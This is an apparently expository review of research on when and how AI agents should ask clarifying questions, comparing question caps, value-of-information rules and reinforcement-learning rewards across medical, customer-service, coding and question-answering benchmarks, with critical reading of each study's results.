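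The flat results for notes don't prove that a fourth or fifth question is useless. Each question about a note improved the score by 1.6 points on average, and the total improvement with a cap of five was only 1.9 points. The system therefore seems to have asked little more than one question per visit, so it rarely reached the cap. There were also some gaps the clinician couldn't help fill. In an audit of earlier drafts, about a third of the missing facts were in the patient's chart, and another 15% were in the transcript but the system had omitted them.

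About 9% of the 21,309 questions made the document worse. In 39% of these cases, the system asked about something that the draft or transcript had already settled. In another 40%, the answer contained nothing new, but the system rewrote the document and introduced errors, where a Bayesian agent would have left the draft alone. A lower cap would reduce the number of such questions without making the remaining ones better, so Cohen and colleagues recommend that the system not edit the draft after an answer that adds nothing new.

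They also replayed the conversations with a limit on difficulty, stopping each one at the first question a language model had rated too hard. The notes improved nearly as much when the system could ask only yes/no questions and questions about a single fact. The codes needed harder questions with several options. For the notes, a designer could therefore reduce the burden on clinicians by limiting the difficulty of questions instead of their number.

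All these scores are probably too favourable to asking. The simulated clinician could see the reference document, whereas a real one might misremember or not reply. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the drafts, asked the questions, played the clinician and judged the results. The study didn't measure how much time the questions would take.

Raising the cap also stopped helping in customer-service tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the maximum number of questions on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at intermediate caps, then levelled off or fell. Caps above 16 made conversations longer without increasing success. Deng and colleagues suggest that redundant exchanges distract the agent. Even with complete instructions from the start, the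 agent succeeded in only 18% of tasks, so missing information was only a small part of its difficulties.

The choice of cap can change which model looks best. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), which tests clarification before a long web search, a GPT model improved the results most with one or two questions, but Baidu's ERNIE improved them most with three. A higher cap makes a model's score depend less on finding the most important ambiguity immediately and more on continuing to ask good questions.

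### When mistakes are irreparable

A cap on questions that is harmless for one request may be dangerous over a long period if a single mistake can do permanent damage. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) analyse an agent that acts T times. At each step, it either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do in that situation. The probability that the agent gets through all T steps is the product of each action's chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never learns how risky its actions were.

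Regret here is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows. They assume that advice carries over between similar situations, in that using the mentor's action from one situation in another adds a risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two.

Even with that assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approaches zero, worst-case regret approaches 1. The agent then almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would almost certainly have avoided. A fixed cap on the total number of questions is an extreme case of a share that approaches zero.

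The proof represents situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and divides that range into equal sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky action, and nothing learned in one section helps in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least 90% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time, or about 450,000 times. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving them all is about e^(−11.25), or roughly 0.001%.

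Gulati and colleagues cite this work as proof that agents must ask at a constant rate or risk catastrophe. But Plaut and colleagues also show that the rate can fall towards zero under further conditions:

- The agent knows a class of possible policies that includes the mentor's. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation.
- The class is simple enough to learn. One way to meet this condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how long an adversary who picks the situations one by one can keep a learner making mistakes.
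- Alternatively, the class can have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. In that case the situations must also be "smooth", meaning that they come from distributions that don't concentrate too heavily on any small region.
- Advice still carries over between similar situations, as before.

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each policy. At occasional random steps, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. At other steps, it picks a policy according to the weights and asks the mentor only if the mentor hasn't already recommended that policy's action in a similar enough situation. Learning the weights limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

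If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)},$$

and the bound on regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, with n = 1 and a million steps, the agent asks at about 10% of them. With n = 10, it asks at about 72%, and the share falls to 10% only after 10⁴² steps. The result shows that an agent can become self-sufficient in principle, but it doesn't justify a low cap in practice.

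Many clarifying questions don't meet these conditions. An agent can ask less often over time if a single rule determines who receives salary data, because each answer helps it learn that rule. But if every department has its own unrelated arrangement, the agent learns nothing about one department from an answer about another, as with the sections in the proof.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to agents that also have to earn rewards and whose actions affect which situations they face later. The paper's example of the difficulty is a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without help, an agent can only find out which is which by trying one, and it risks being stuck with low rewards. With a mentor and similar learnability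 conditions, both the share of steps on which the agent asks a question and the average regret per step approach zero. The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may end up just as careless.

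## Experiments that compare the rules

Two studies from 2026 tested a value-of-information rule against simpler rules for deciding when to ask, using the same tasks, and a third applied a similar calculation to the settings of software tools. In most comparisons the value-of-information rule did at least as well as the others, often with fewer questions. Its advantage is clearest when the penalty for asking is moderate. Asking as much as possible can do as well or better when the penalty is close to zero, as can never asking when it is very large.

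### Animals, diagnoses, flights and shopping

Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash four tasks:

- In a game of 20 Questions, the agent identifies one of 100 animals. A correct guess is worth 1.
- In medical diagnosis, it chooses between 15 diseases, using records of real conversations between doctors and patients. A correct diagnosis is worth 10.
- In flight booking, it sees five earlier choices by a user and predicts which of three new flights the user will prefer.
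- In online shopping, it buys a product from a request that lacks details such as size or colour. GPT-4o scores the purchase from 0 to 1.

Each question carries a fixed penalty c. At every turn, the VoI agent estimates the value of several questions and asks the highest-valued one if that value exceeds c. The experiments compare it with an agent that never asks, agents that ask a fixed number of questions, an agent prompted to stop asking when ready, and agents that ask until their stated confidence reaches 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

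The table compares the VoI agent with the best of nine rival settings. The animal game and the diagnosis share one score.

| Model and task | Best rival, c = 0.01 | VoI, c = 0.01 | Best rival, c = 0.05 | VoI, c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, animals and diagnosis | 14.40 | 14.14 | 8.30 | 9.07 |
| GPT-4.1, flights | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1, shopping | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
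| Gemini, animals and diagnosis | 5.96 | 7.38 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| Gemini, flights | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Gemini, shopping | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The VoI agent leads in seven of these 12 comparisons, ties in two and trails narrowly in three. Dong and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions, but the January 2026 version of the paper doesn't list those conditions. The tables have no margins of error, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 means little.

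The best rival varies between comparisons. For GPT-4.1, it asks up to 20 questions about animals and diagnoses when c is 0.01, but none about shopping when c is 0.05. A designer would have to run the tests to identify the best rival, whereas the VoI agent came close to it in every comparison without tuning. On flights with c = 0.01, the VoI agent using GPT-4.1 also earned as much reward with an average of 1.5 questions as GPT-4.1 did with a fixed four.

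Two example conversations with c = 0.05 show how the stakes affect when the agent stops. In the animal game, the VoI agent stopped after eight questions with the right animal, while an agent with a confidence threshold of 0.9 asked 17. In the diagnosis, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions, 90% confident in the wrong disease, while the VoI agent asked 13 and identified the right one.

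The other methods had to use the same setting for both tasks, even though a correct answer is worth ten times as much in the diagnosis task as in the animal task. This accounts for much of the VoI agent's lead with GPT-4.1. With c = 0.05, a designer who chose a confidence threshold of 0.7 for the animals and ten questions for each diagnosis would have scored 8.96, close to the VoI agent's 9.07. The value-of-information rule sets a separate stopping point for each task automatically, but a designer with only a few known tasks could find them by trial and error.

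### When questions become expensive

Dong and colleagues define utility as the reward minus c for each question. The shared score covers more than one conversation, and the figures are consistent with a sum over ten animal games and one diagnosis. A perfect score is therefore 20, and asking five questions in every conversation subtracts 55c, not 5c.

Gemini was also tested on these two tasks over a wider range of costs. In that test, the five-question rule's score falls from 3.65 to 0.90 when the cost c rises from 0.05 to 0.10. The drop of 2.75 equals 55 × 0.05.

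| Cost c | Best rival | Its score | VoI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues cite the VoI agent's lead of 1.36 over its best rival in the abstract of the version they published in July 2026. That is about 0.12 per conversation over 11 conversations. The size of the lead is also uncertain, because the two sets of results disagree. For Gemini at c = 0.05, the VoI agent scores 5.01 and leads by 1.36 in one set, but scores 4.05 and leads by 0.26 in the other.

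At a cost of 0.20 per question, the VoI agent asks too many questions, since it would have done better never to ask. The detailed results for c = 0.05 suggest that this happens in the animal game. There, Gemini asked an average of 4.2 questions, which cost 0.21 and raised its accuracy from 1% to 15%, a gain worth 0.14. It therefore lost 0.07 per game compared with guessing at once. In the diagnosis task, seven questions cost 0.35 and raised accuracy from 6% to 50%, a gain worth 4.4.

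Asking about diagnoses would still be worthwhile at the higher cost. If those accuracy figures carry over, an agent that guessed every animal immediately and asked seven questions per diagnosis would score about 3.7 at c = 0.20, well above both the VoI agent and the agent that never asks. A value-of-information rule should produce this behaviour because it accounts for what each task is worth, so the agent's estimates are probably at fault.

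When the cost c rose from 0.01 to 0.05, GPT-4.1's average number of questions fell only from 11.8 to 11.5 in the animal game and from 8.1 to 8.0 in the diagnosis. On flights and shopping, it asked about 40% fewer questions.

### Better questions or better timing

Dong and colleagues say that they used a predefined set of questions so that the experiment would test when the agent asks rather than what it asks. But in their prompts for the animal game and the diagnosis task, the model writes five new yes/no questions at each turn, and the VoI agent asks the one with the highest estimated value. The rival agents ask the only question the model writes for them. For diagnoses, only the VoI agent's prompt includes advice to choose questions that roughly halve the list of diseases.

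This could explain why, with Gemini, the VoI agent gave the right diagnosis 55% of the time after an average of 7.6 questions, while asking a fixed ten questions gave the right diagnosis 30% of the time. Stopping earlier can't by itself make a diagnosis more accurate, so the VoI agent must have asked better questions or made better use of the answers. With GPT-4.1, both rules reached 78%, and the VoI agent's only advantage was asking about two fewer questions. A fairer test would let every agent choose from the same five questions and change only the rule for stopping.

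Every question in the study had a fixed list of possible answers, so the results don't show how well the rule would work for an open question such as "What matters to you in a flight?"

The VoI agent did well on diagnoses even though the models were less well calibrated there than on animals. But Dong and colleagues checked calibration only for the most likely option, while the value of a question also depends on the probabilities of the other options and on how they would change after each answer.

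### How REVOIR decides

Dong and colleagues' study includes no entropy gate and no users who correct mistakes. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, from September 2026, has both. At each turn, its agent REVOIR does the following:

1. A language model lists five readings of the request, and the agent gives each a probability based on the model's scores.
2. The agent drafts an answer, and the model scores the draft against each reading. The average score, weighted by probability, is the value of acting.
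3. If the user can correct mistakes, the agent also estimates the score of a second attempt after a correction, minus the cost of the correction. It multiplies this by the chance that the user will need to correct it, and adds the result to the value of acting. It takes that chance to be 1 minus the probability of the likeliest reading.
4. The agent proposes five questions and simulates replies to them. The value of asking a question is the average value of acting after its replies, minus its cost.
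5. If the best question is worth more than acting, the agent asks it. Otherwise it gives the answer it drafted.

Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The agent gives the 1947 film a probability of 0.6 and the 1994 remake 0.4. Its draft answer, "Edmund Gwenn", scores 1 for the original and 0 for the remake, so answering now has an expected score of 0.6. Asking which film the user means would lead to a correct answer either way, for an expected score of 1. A short question carries no penalty, so the agent asks.

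If the user can correct the answer just as easily, acting is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. Asking and acting are then worth the same, so the agent answers and waits to see whether the user objects.

The main alternative, REIGN, uses the same procedure as REVOIR but values a belief by how low its entropy is, regardless of how good the resulting answer would be. Any difference between their results should therefore come from the measure of value. Another method uses the same list of readings and asks questions until entropy falls below a threshold, which the researchers tuned on separate examples. The study also includes ReAct, a common prompting method in which the model writes a thought before each action, and a model the researchers fine-tuned to ask questions.

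### Answering ambiguous questions

The first test uses CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, who has one meaning in mind, and scores the final answer from 0 to 1. The agent can ask up to ten clarifying questions. In one version, the agent's first answer ends the conversation, and in the other, the user can correct the agent up to five times.

The table gives the results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. "Clarifications" means questions plus corrections. If a method has several settings, the table shows the one with the highest score. It also shows REVOIR with its smallest word budget.

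| Method | Questions, no corrections | Score | Clarifications, with corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 3.3 | 0.451 | 4.3 | 0.507 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| ReAct, several samples | 5.6 | 0.564 | 6.5 | 0.568 |
| REIGN | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.6 | 0.569 |
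| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |

The scores fall within a narrow range. Even a model that is given the correct answer and only rephrases it scores 0.619, so most of the methods that ask questions capture between a fifth and two-thirds of the possible improvement over answering immediately.

REIGN's best score with corrections is slightly higher than REVOIR's, at 0.58 against 0.57, but it needs 6.9 clarifications compared with REVOIR's 3.6. The difference in score is probably noise, because there are only 380 test cases and REIGN's score rises and falls by as much as 0.02 as its word budget grows. The difference in clarifications is much too large to be noise, and it is expected in theory because REIGN keeps resolving uncertainty that no longer affects the answer.

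With corrections allowed, the agent using the entropy threshold asked an average of 9.9 questions out of a maximum of ten. Evidently it almost never reached the required entropy and stopped only because it hit the limit. This resembles the loop that an entropy gate can enter when its questions don't reduce the remaining uncertainty.

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when users could correct it. The total number of clarifications also fell, except at the smallest word budget, where it rose from 1.9 to 2.2. ReAct asked more questions when corrections were possible, although its prompt allowed it to commit to an answer sooner and learn from the user's reaction.

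Without corrections, the highest score was 0.564, from a version of ReAct that samples 20 responses, takes a vote on whether to ask or answer, and has a model pick the best response from the winning side. REVOIR scored 0.553 but processed less than a third as much text. The fine-tuned model did worse than answering at once. REVOIR's designers suspect that fine-tuning rewarded questions for making a reference answer more predictable rather than for improving the model's own answer.

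The pattern was similar with GPT-5.4-mini. Without corrections, REIGN and the entropy threshold came close to REVOIR's score but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. ReAct asked very few and scored lower.

The researchers also ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model writes to itself before it responds. Above the "low" level, the model asked for very few clarifications, and its answers improved little and unevenly. They conclude that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether a question would help. A designer can't rely on more reasoning to keep a model from asking too few questions.

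Claude Haiku 4.5 asked few questions under any method. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it did some reasoning and answered without asking than it did with any method that asked questions. Its answer to the question about Santa listed the actors from four versions of the story, so it was correct whichever one the user meant, and the scoring doesn't penalise length. An assistant can sometimes cover every reading instead of asking, if the user doesn't mind a longer answer, but an agent that has to send a confidential report to one of two people can't do this.

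The automatic score is only a rough guide to what people prefer. Eight human judges compared pairs of answers. They preferred one answer in 57 cases, and the score favoured the same answer in 41 of those. In another 39 cases, they judged the two answers equally good.

### Cooking to someone's taste

In ADAPT, the second test, an agent prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The score is the percentage of preferences that the result satisfies. Users can answer questions but don't correct mistakes. The table shows results with Llama 3.1 70B for users whose preferences did not appear in any training data or examples.

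| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, whole sets of preferences | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences and examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR's best version satisfies 13 percentage points more of users' preferences than the fine-tuned agent, while asking about a fifth as many questions. For users whose preferences did appear in the examples, the lead is nearly 15 points, but in that case the prompt contains the profile of the person the agent is cooking for.

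Much of the improvement comes from how the agent represents its belief. One version of REVOIR considers six complete sets of preferences, while another gives a separate probability to each of 16 possible preferences, such as "prefers butter over oil". Without examples, the first version does slightly worse than ReAct and the second does far better. Both versions use the value-of-information rule and ask roughly two questions.

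It is therefore hard to tell how much the rule itself contributes. The ADAPT results include no agent that keeps the same separate probabilities but uses an entropy gate, and none that asks two questions every time. REVOIR also asks all its questions before it starts to cook, whereas the other agents can ask as they go. Its designers consider this a handicap, since REVOIR can't ask about problems that arise during the task.

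### Choosing the settings of a tool

Agents often act by calling software tools, which need exact values for settings such as a date or a recipient. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) bases the agent's belief on the values that each tool accepts. If the user leaves open a setting with k possible values, each value gets a probability of 1/k. The probability of a complete tool call is the product of the probabilities of its values.

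The value of a question is the expected rise in the probability of the most likely call. Suri and colleagues call this the expected value of perfect information, but it corresponds to the ordinary value of information when a correct call is worth 1 and any other call is worth 0. Their agent, SAGE-Agent, subtracts λ from a question's value for each time it has already asked about the same setting. It stops asking when the best question's net value is less than α times the probability of the most likely call.

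Suppose that one tool is under consideration and the most likely call has probability p. A truthful answer about a setting with k possible values raises p to kp, so the question is worth (k − 1)p. A first question about that setting costs nothing, so the agent asks it unless

$$(k-1)\,p < \alpha p, \quad \text{that is, unless} \quad k - 1 < \alpha.$$

The probability p cancels out. When α is at most 1, the agent asks about every open setting at least once, no matter how many there are. This avoids a weakness of one-step lookahead, which can lead the agent to ask nothing when many settings are open, because the first question adds too little by itself.

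But the rule doesn't account for the stakes. If a tool for sending reports has one setting for the recipient and another for the cover colour, each with two options, the agent places equal value on asking about either. The rule also doesn't use past correspondence, so the agent can't, for example, be 80% sure that the report is for Sam Lee.

The growing cost stops the agent from repeating a question endlessly. Suppose a setting has two values, with p = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, and the user keeps replying "I don't know." The question is worth 0.5 the first time, then 0.4 and 0.3 after costs. The fourth time it would be worth 0.2, below the stopping level of 0.25, so the agent asks three times and then acts.

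Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on 716 requests involving 92 tools for documents, vehicles, shares, travel and files. Some requests lacked details and others were impossible to carry out as stated. The test used a language model to simulate the user and compared the agent's tool calls with the correct ones. On ambiguous requests, SAGE-Agent had 7% to 39% higher coverage than agents that used prompting or other measures of uncertainty, and those agents asked 1.5 to 2.7 times as many questions. An agent can therefore benefit considerably from knowing which values a tool accepts, even if it treats all mistakes as equally bad.

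### Simulated users and assumed costs

All three studies rely on simulated users, who never tire of questions. In CondAmbigQA, the simulator is given an unambiguous version of its own question, so its intended meaning is fixed from the start. When the agent asks about something else, the simulator replies that the agent's question is irrelevant. A real person may not have thought about a distinction until the agent raised it.

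Using simulated users could bias the comparisons in two directions. A simulated user answers the seventh question as carefully as the first, so an agent loses nothing by asking seven, and the scores probably favour entropy gates. With real users, a value-of-information rule might have a larger lead because its conversations are shorter. However, if real answers are vaguer than REVOIR and the agent from Dong and colleagues predict, both agents will overestimate the value of their questions, while an agent that asks a fixed number won't ask more.

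The REVOIR paper calls tests with real users an important next step. In White and colleagues' study, 40 people played the photograph-guessing game, but the study tested a single entropy gate and did not compare rules.

The researchers also set the cost of a question, c, themselves, and their choice can change which rule does best. In Dong and colleagues' test with Gemini, doubling c from 0.05 to 0.10 turns the VoI agent's largest lead into a loss. With GPT-4.1 and c = 0.01, the rule that asks up to 20 questions does slightly better than the VoI agent.

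REVOIR's results show the same dependence. Its designers subtracted a fixed penalty from the score for each clarification and varied its size. For Llama 3.1 8B without corrections, REVOIR beat the other methods that ask questions when the penalty exceeded 0.008. But above about 0.022, answering immediately scored higher than REVOIR at every word budget tested. Those budgets were not designed for such a high penalty, since they penalize only long messages and most clarifying questions are short. An agent given the actual penalty per question might have stopped asking sooner.

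No single study compares all the rules. Dong and colleagues test confidence thresholds and fixed numbers of questions but no entropy gate, while REVOIR's baselines include entropy gates but not confidence thresholds or fixed numbers of questions. The studies use different tasks and models, so a designer can't combine their results into one ranking.

### Looking one question ahead

Dong and colleagues' agent and REVOIR both use one-step lookahead, which should have kept the agent from asking anything in the animal game. The agent evaluates a question as if it will guess one animal right after the reply, which can be "yes", "no" or "maybe". With 100 equally likely animals, a question can therefore raise its chance of being right from 1% to at most 3%. That gain is worth 0.02, which is less than a penalty of 0.05 for asking.

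With a cost of c = 0.05 per question, GPT-4.1 asked more than 11 questions per game and named the right animal 74% of the time. After subtracting the cost of its questions, it earned about 0.17 per game, compared with 0.01 for guessing immediately. In the example conversation, the agent estimated that asking whether the animal is a mammal was worth 0.26. That estimate could only be right if the second and third most likely animals had a combined probability of at least 26%, which is implausible at the start of the game.

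The agent probably kept asking because its estimates were too high. This can happen because it prompts the model for each new belief instead of using Bayes' rule. In this game, the overestimates made up for the short lookahead, and the result was good. With Gemini, the agent asked roughly four questions and then guessed, so the overestimates led it to use questions on a search it didn't finish.

Dong and colleagues expect better calibration to improve their method. That seems likely for diagnoses, where there are only 15 possibilities and a correct answer is worth 10. But in a long search with a modest reward, accurate estimates could make a one-step agent stop asking questions, unless it also learned to plan several questions ahead.

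## Training models to ask when it helps

REVOIR decides whether to ask a question by simulating 25 replies at every turn. A designer can instead use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to ask before it is deployed. The model holds many practice conversations, each of which receives a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher rewards more likely. The designer knows what the user wants in these conversations, so the reward can measure how much a reply helped. The trained model then decides whether to ask as part of its ordinary response.

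### Rewarding the right question at the right time

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe a training method called CIGAsk, which adds together three rewards. The first is for the final answer, and ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how closely its words match the correct answer. The second is for each question, and depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a language model gives to the correct answer:

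$$G = \log P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{with reply}) - \log P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{without reply}).$$

Suppose the model gives Sam Lee a probability of 0.8 and Sam Patel 0.2, and a truthful reply makes the model certain which Sam the user meant. With natural logarithms, the gain is log(1/0.2) = 1.61 if the user meant Patel and log(1/0.8) = 0.22 if the user meant Lee. The average is 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.50 nats, or 0.72 bits, which is the expected information gain. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average reward equals the expected information gain. Training needs only the user's actual reply, not every possible reply.

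The probabilities come from a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. When Li and colleagues used the model being trained instead, the final answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

The third reward concerns when to ask. It uses labels in the training data that mark each request as ambiguous or clear.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
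| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

With these numbers, asking is better when the probability q that a request is ambiguous is above 1/3, because asking earns 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q) on average and not asking earns −0.3q. Doubling every number in the table would not change this threshold. The other two rewards can lower it, because a useful reply also earns credit for the question and improves the answer.

For each training request, the model produces five conversations with up to three questions each, while GPT-4o plays a user who knows the intended meaning. Training then favours the conversations and questions that scored above the average for that request.

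The main test uses 1,952 questions about company finances from the PACIFIC dataset. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Method | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt that requires a question | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| ReAct prompt | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Fine-tuned on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
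| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the when-to-ask reward | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without the information reward | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |

The last two rows show the effect of removing each reward. Without the when-to-ask reward, the model asked questions on only 17% of ambiguous requests, because the information reward neither rewards nor penalizes conversations without questions. Without the information reward, the model still asked often, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

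Li and colleagues conclude that prompting isn't enough, because prompted models either ask every time or ask vague questions. However, the model that always asked had a prompt that required it to. The ReAct results are better evidence that prompting fails, because ReAct left the choice to the model, and the model asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. In one example of vague questioning, a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount" that the table lists for both 2018 and 2019. The prompted model asks for more context, the user repeats the question, and the model gives a wrong figure. CIGAsk asks which period the user means and gets the right figure. But the simulated user had instructions to push back on vague questions, and a real user might have given the year.

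CIGAsk also asks many needless questions. About 16% of PACIFIC's training requests are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, then out of 1,000 requests the model would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about 61% of the requests it asks about would be clear. A different model, Gemma-2-9B, given the same training, asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, so the rewards alone don't determine how much a model over-asks. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of this difference may be chance.

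### An information reward for tool-using agents

Deng and colleagues, who found in retail and airline tasks that raising the question cap eventually stops helping, also trained a separate small model to ask the questions. After each tool call, this "clarifier" reads the conversation and decides whether to ask the user a question. Its reward is the average rise, per word or word fragment, in the log-probability of a written description of the user's goal.

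In one of their examples, a customer wants to exchange black trainers for grey leather ones and to use a particular gift card. Asking for the payment method reveals the card number, which raises the average log-probability from −3.26 to −2.62 and earns a reward of 0.65. Asking the customer to confirm the new shoes reveals nothing new and earns −0.05. Not asking always earns zero. The reward therefore favours asking only when the expected gain is positive, much as a strict-improvement rule does, but the gain is in information and there is no separate penalty for asking.

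The table compares clarifiers that all assist the same agent, Qwen3-8B.

| Clarifier | Questions per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.4% |
| Small model, untrained | 4.2 | 14.9% |
| Small model, rewarded by a language-model judge | 2.9 | 13.2% |
| Small model, information reward | 1.3 | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, untrained | 3.9 | 18.1% |

Training cut the number of questions by more than two-thirds and raised success slightly. The trained clarifier, which has 1.7 billion parameters, did about as well as the far larger DeepSeek model while asking a third as many questions. Training that rewarded questions a language model judged to be good led to worse results than never asking.

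Across five agents, the trained clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task and raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. That average gives the 50 airline tasks the same weight as the 115 retail tasks. The gain was 5.4 points on airline tasks but only 1.4 on retail, so weighting every task equally reduces the overall gain from 3.7 points to about 2.6.

Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding only the probability of the goal after the reply, without subtracting the probability before it. Success fell to 12.8%, which they take as evidence for measuring the change. But their method compares candidate questions from the same point in a conversation, so the earlier probability is the same for all of them, and subtracting it can't change which question scores highest. It could matter only if the two versions scored the choice not to ask differently, so some of the gap may be random variation between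 training runs.

### Questions that matter and that users can answer

An information reward requires a correct answer or goal whose probability a model can calculate. Software repair often has no single correct answer, and running the whole repair to score each question would take too long. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) therefore first studied which properties make a question helpful, then rewarded questions that had them.

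The researchers started with 500 reports of real software bugs and had GPT-5 rewrite each one to leave out some kinds of information. A coding agent fixed 43.8% of the bugs with the full reports and 23.7% with the vague ones, as judged by each project's own tests. To find out which omissions mattered, the researchers used Shapley values, which divide credit among factors by averaging over the combinations in which they occur. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure had the strongest association with success (0.18), followed by details of how to make the fix (0.10). The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative.

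Vijayvargiya and colleagues add that the most commonly missing information isn't the most useful, but their figures conflict on this point. The share of vague reports that lack error information is 33% in the text and 65% in the table. If the table is right, error information is both the most commonly missing and the most useful.

The second property is whether the user can answer. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the vague one didn't. Users can usually share a stack trace, but few could describe the order in which the program's internal components run. As the number of questions increased, the agent's success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. Extra questions can therefore take up the user's time and fill the agent's instructions with material it can't use. Success could also level off if the models asked more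 questions about harder bugs.

The resulting reward has four equally weighted parts:

1. The share of questions that the report hasn't already answered.
2. The share that aren't generic or near-duplicates.
3. The share that the user can answer.
4. The average importance of the information they ask for, based on the Shapley values.

A set of questions that fails one part scores zero on that part and every later one. The order matters because users can easily answer questions that repeat the report, so redundant questions would otherwise score well on the third part.

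Vijayvargiya and colleagues used this reward to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that asks all its questions before the coding agent starts. They tested it on 250 vague bug reports.

| Source of questions | Questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 2.5 | 24.4% |
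| CLARITI without the importance reward | 2.2 | 32.0% |
| Full report supplied | – | 41.6% |

CLARITI fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5 but asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered three-quarters of the performance the agent lost when the reports became vague. Training without answerability produced questions that barely helped. Even with it, users could answer only about 37% of CLARITI's questions, roughly one per bug.

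The reward has no penalty for asking a question, but it discourages extra questions because each part of it is a share or an average. Adding a poor question to three good ones lowers the score, and adding a fourth good one doesn't raise it. This may be why CLARITI asks so few questions.

### A checklist of missing facts

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, use a more direct reward. They take ordinary exam questions, remove some of the details, and keep a checklist of what they removed. During training, the model earns 0.8 for a clarifying question that covers part of the checklist and 1 for one that covers all of it, and loses 0.8 for one that covers none. It loses 2 for answering too early and 1 for a wrong final answer.

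On AskBench, Zhao and colleagues' test of questions with missing details, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 62%. The model resolved the whole checklist before 68% of its answers, up from 21%. It asked a redundant question in 3% of conversations, up from 0.3%. For a second model, which they trained to correct false claims, that rate rose to 14%.

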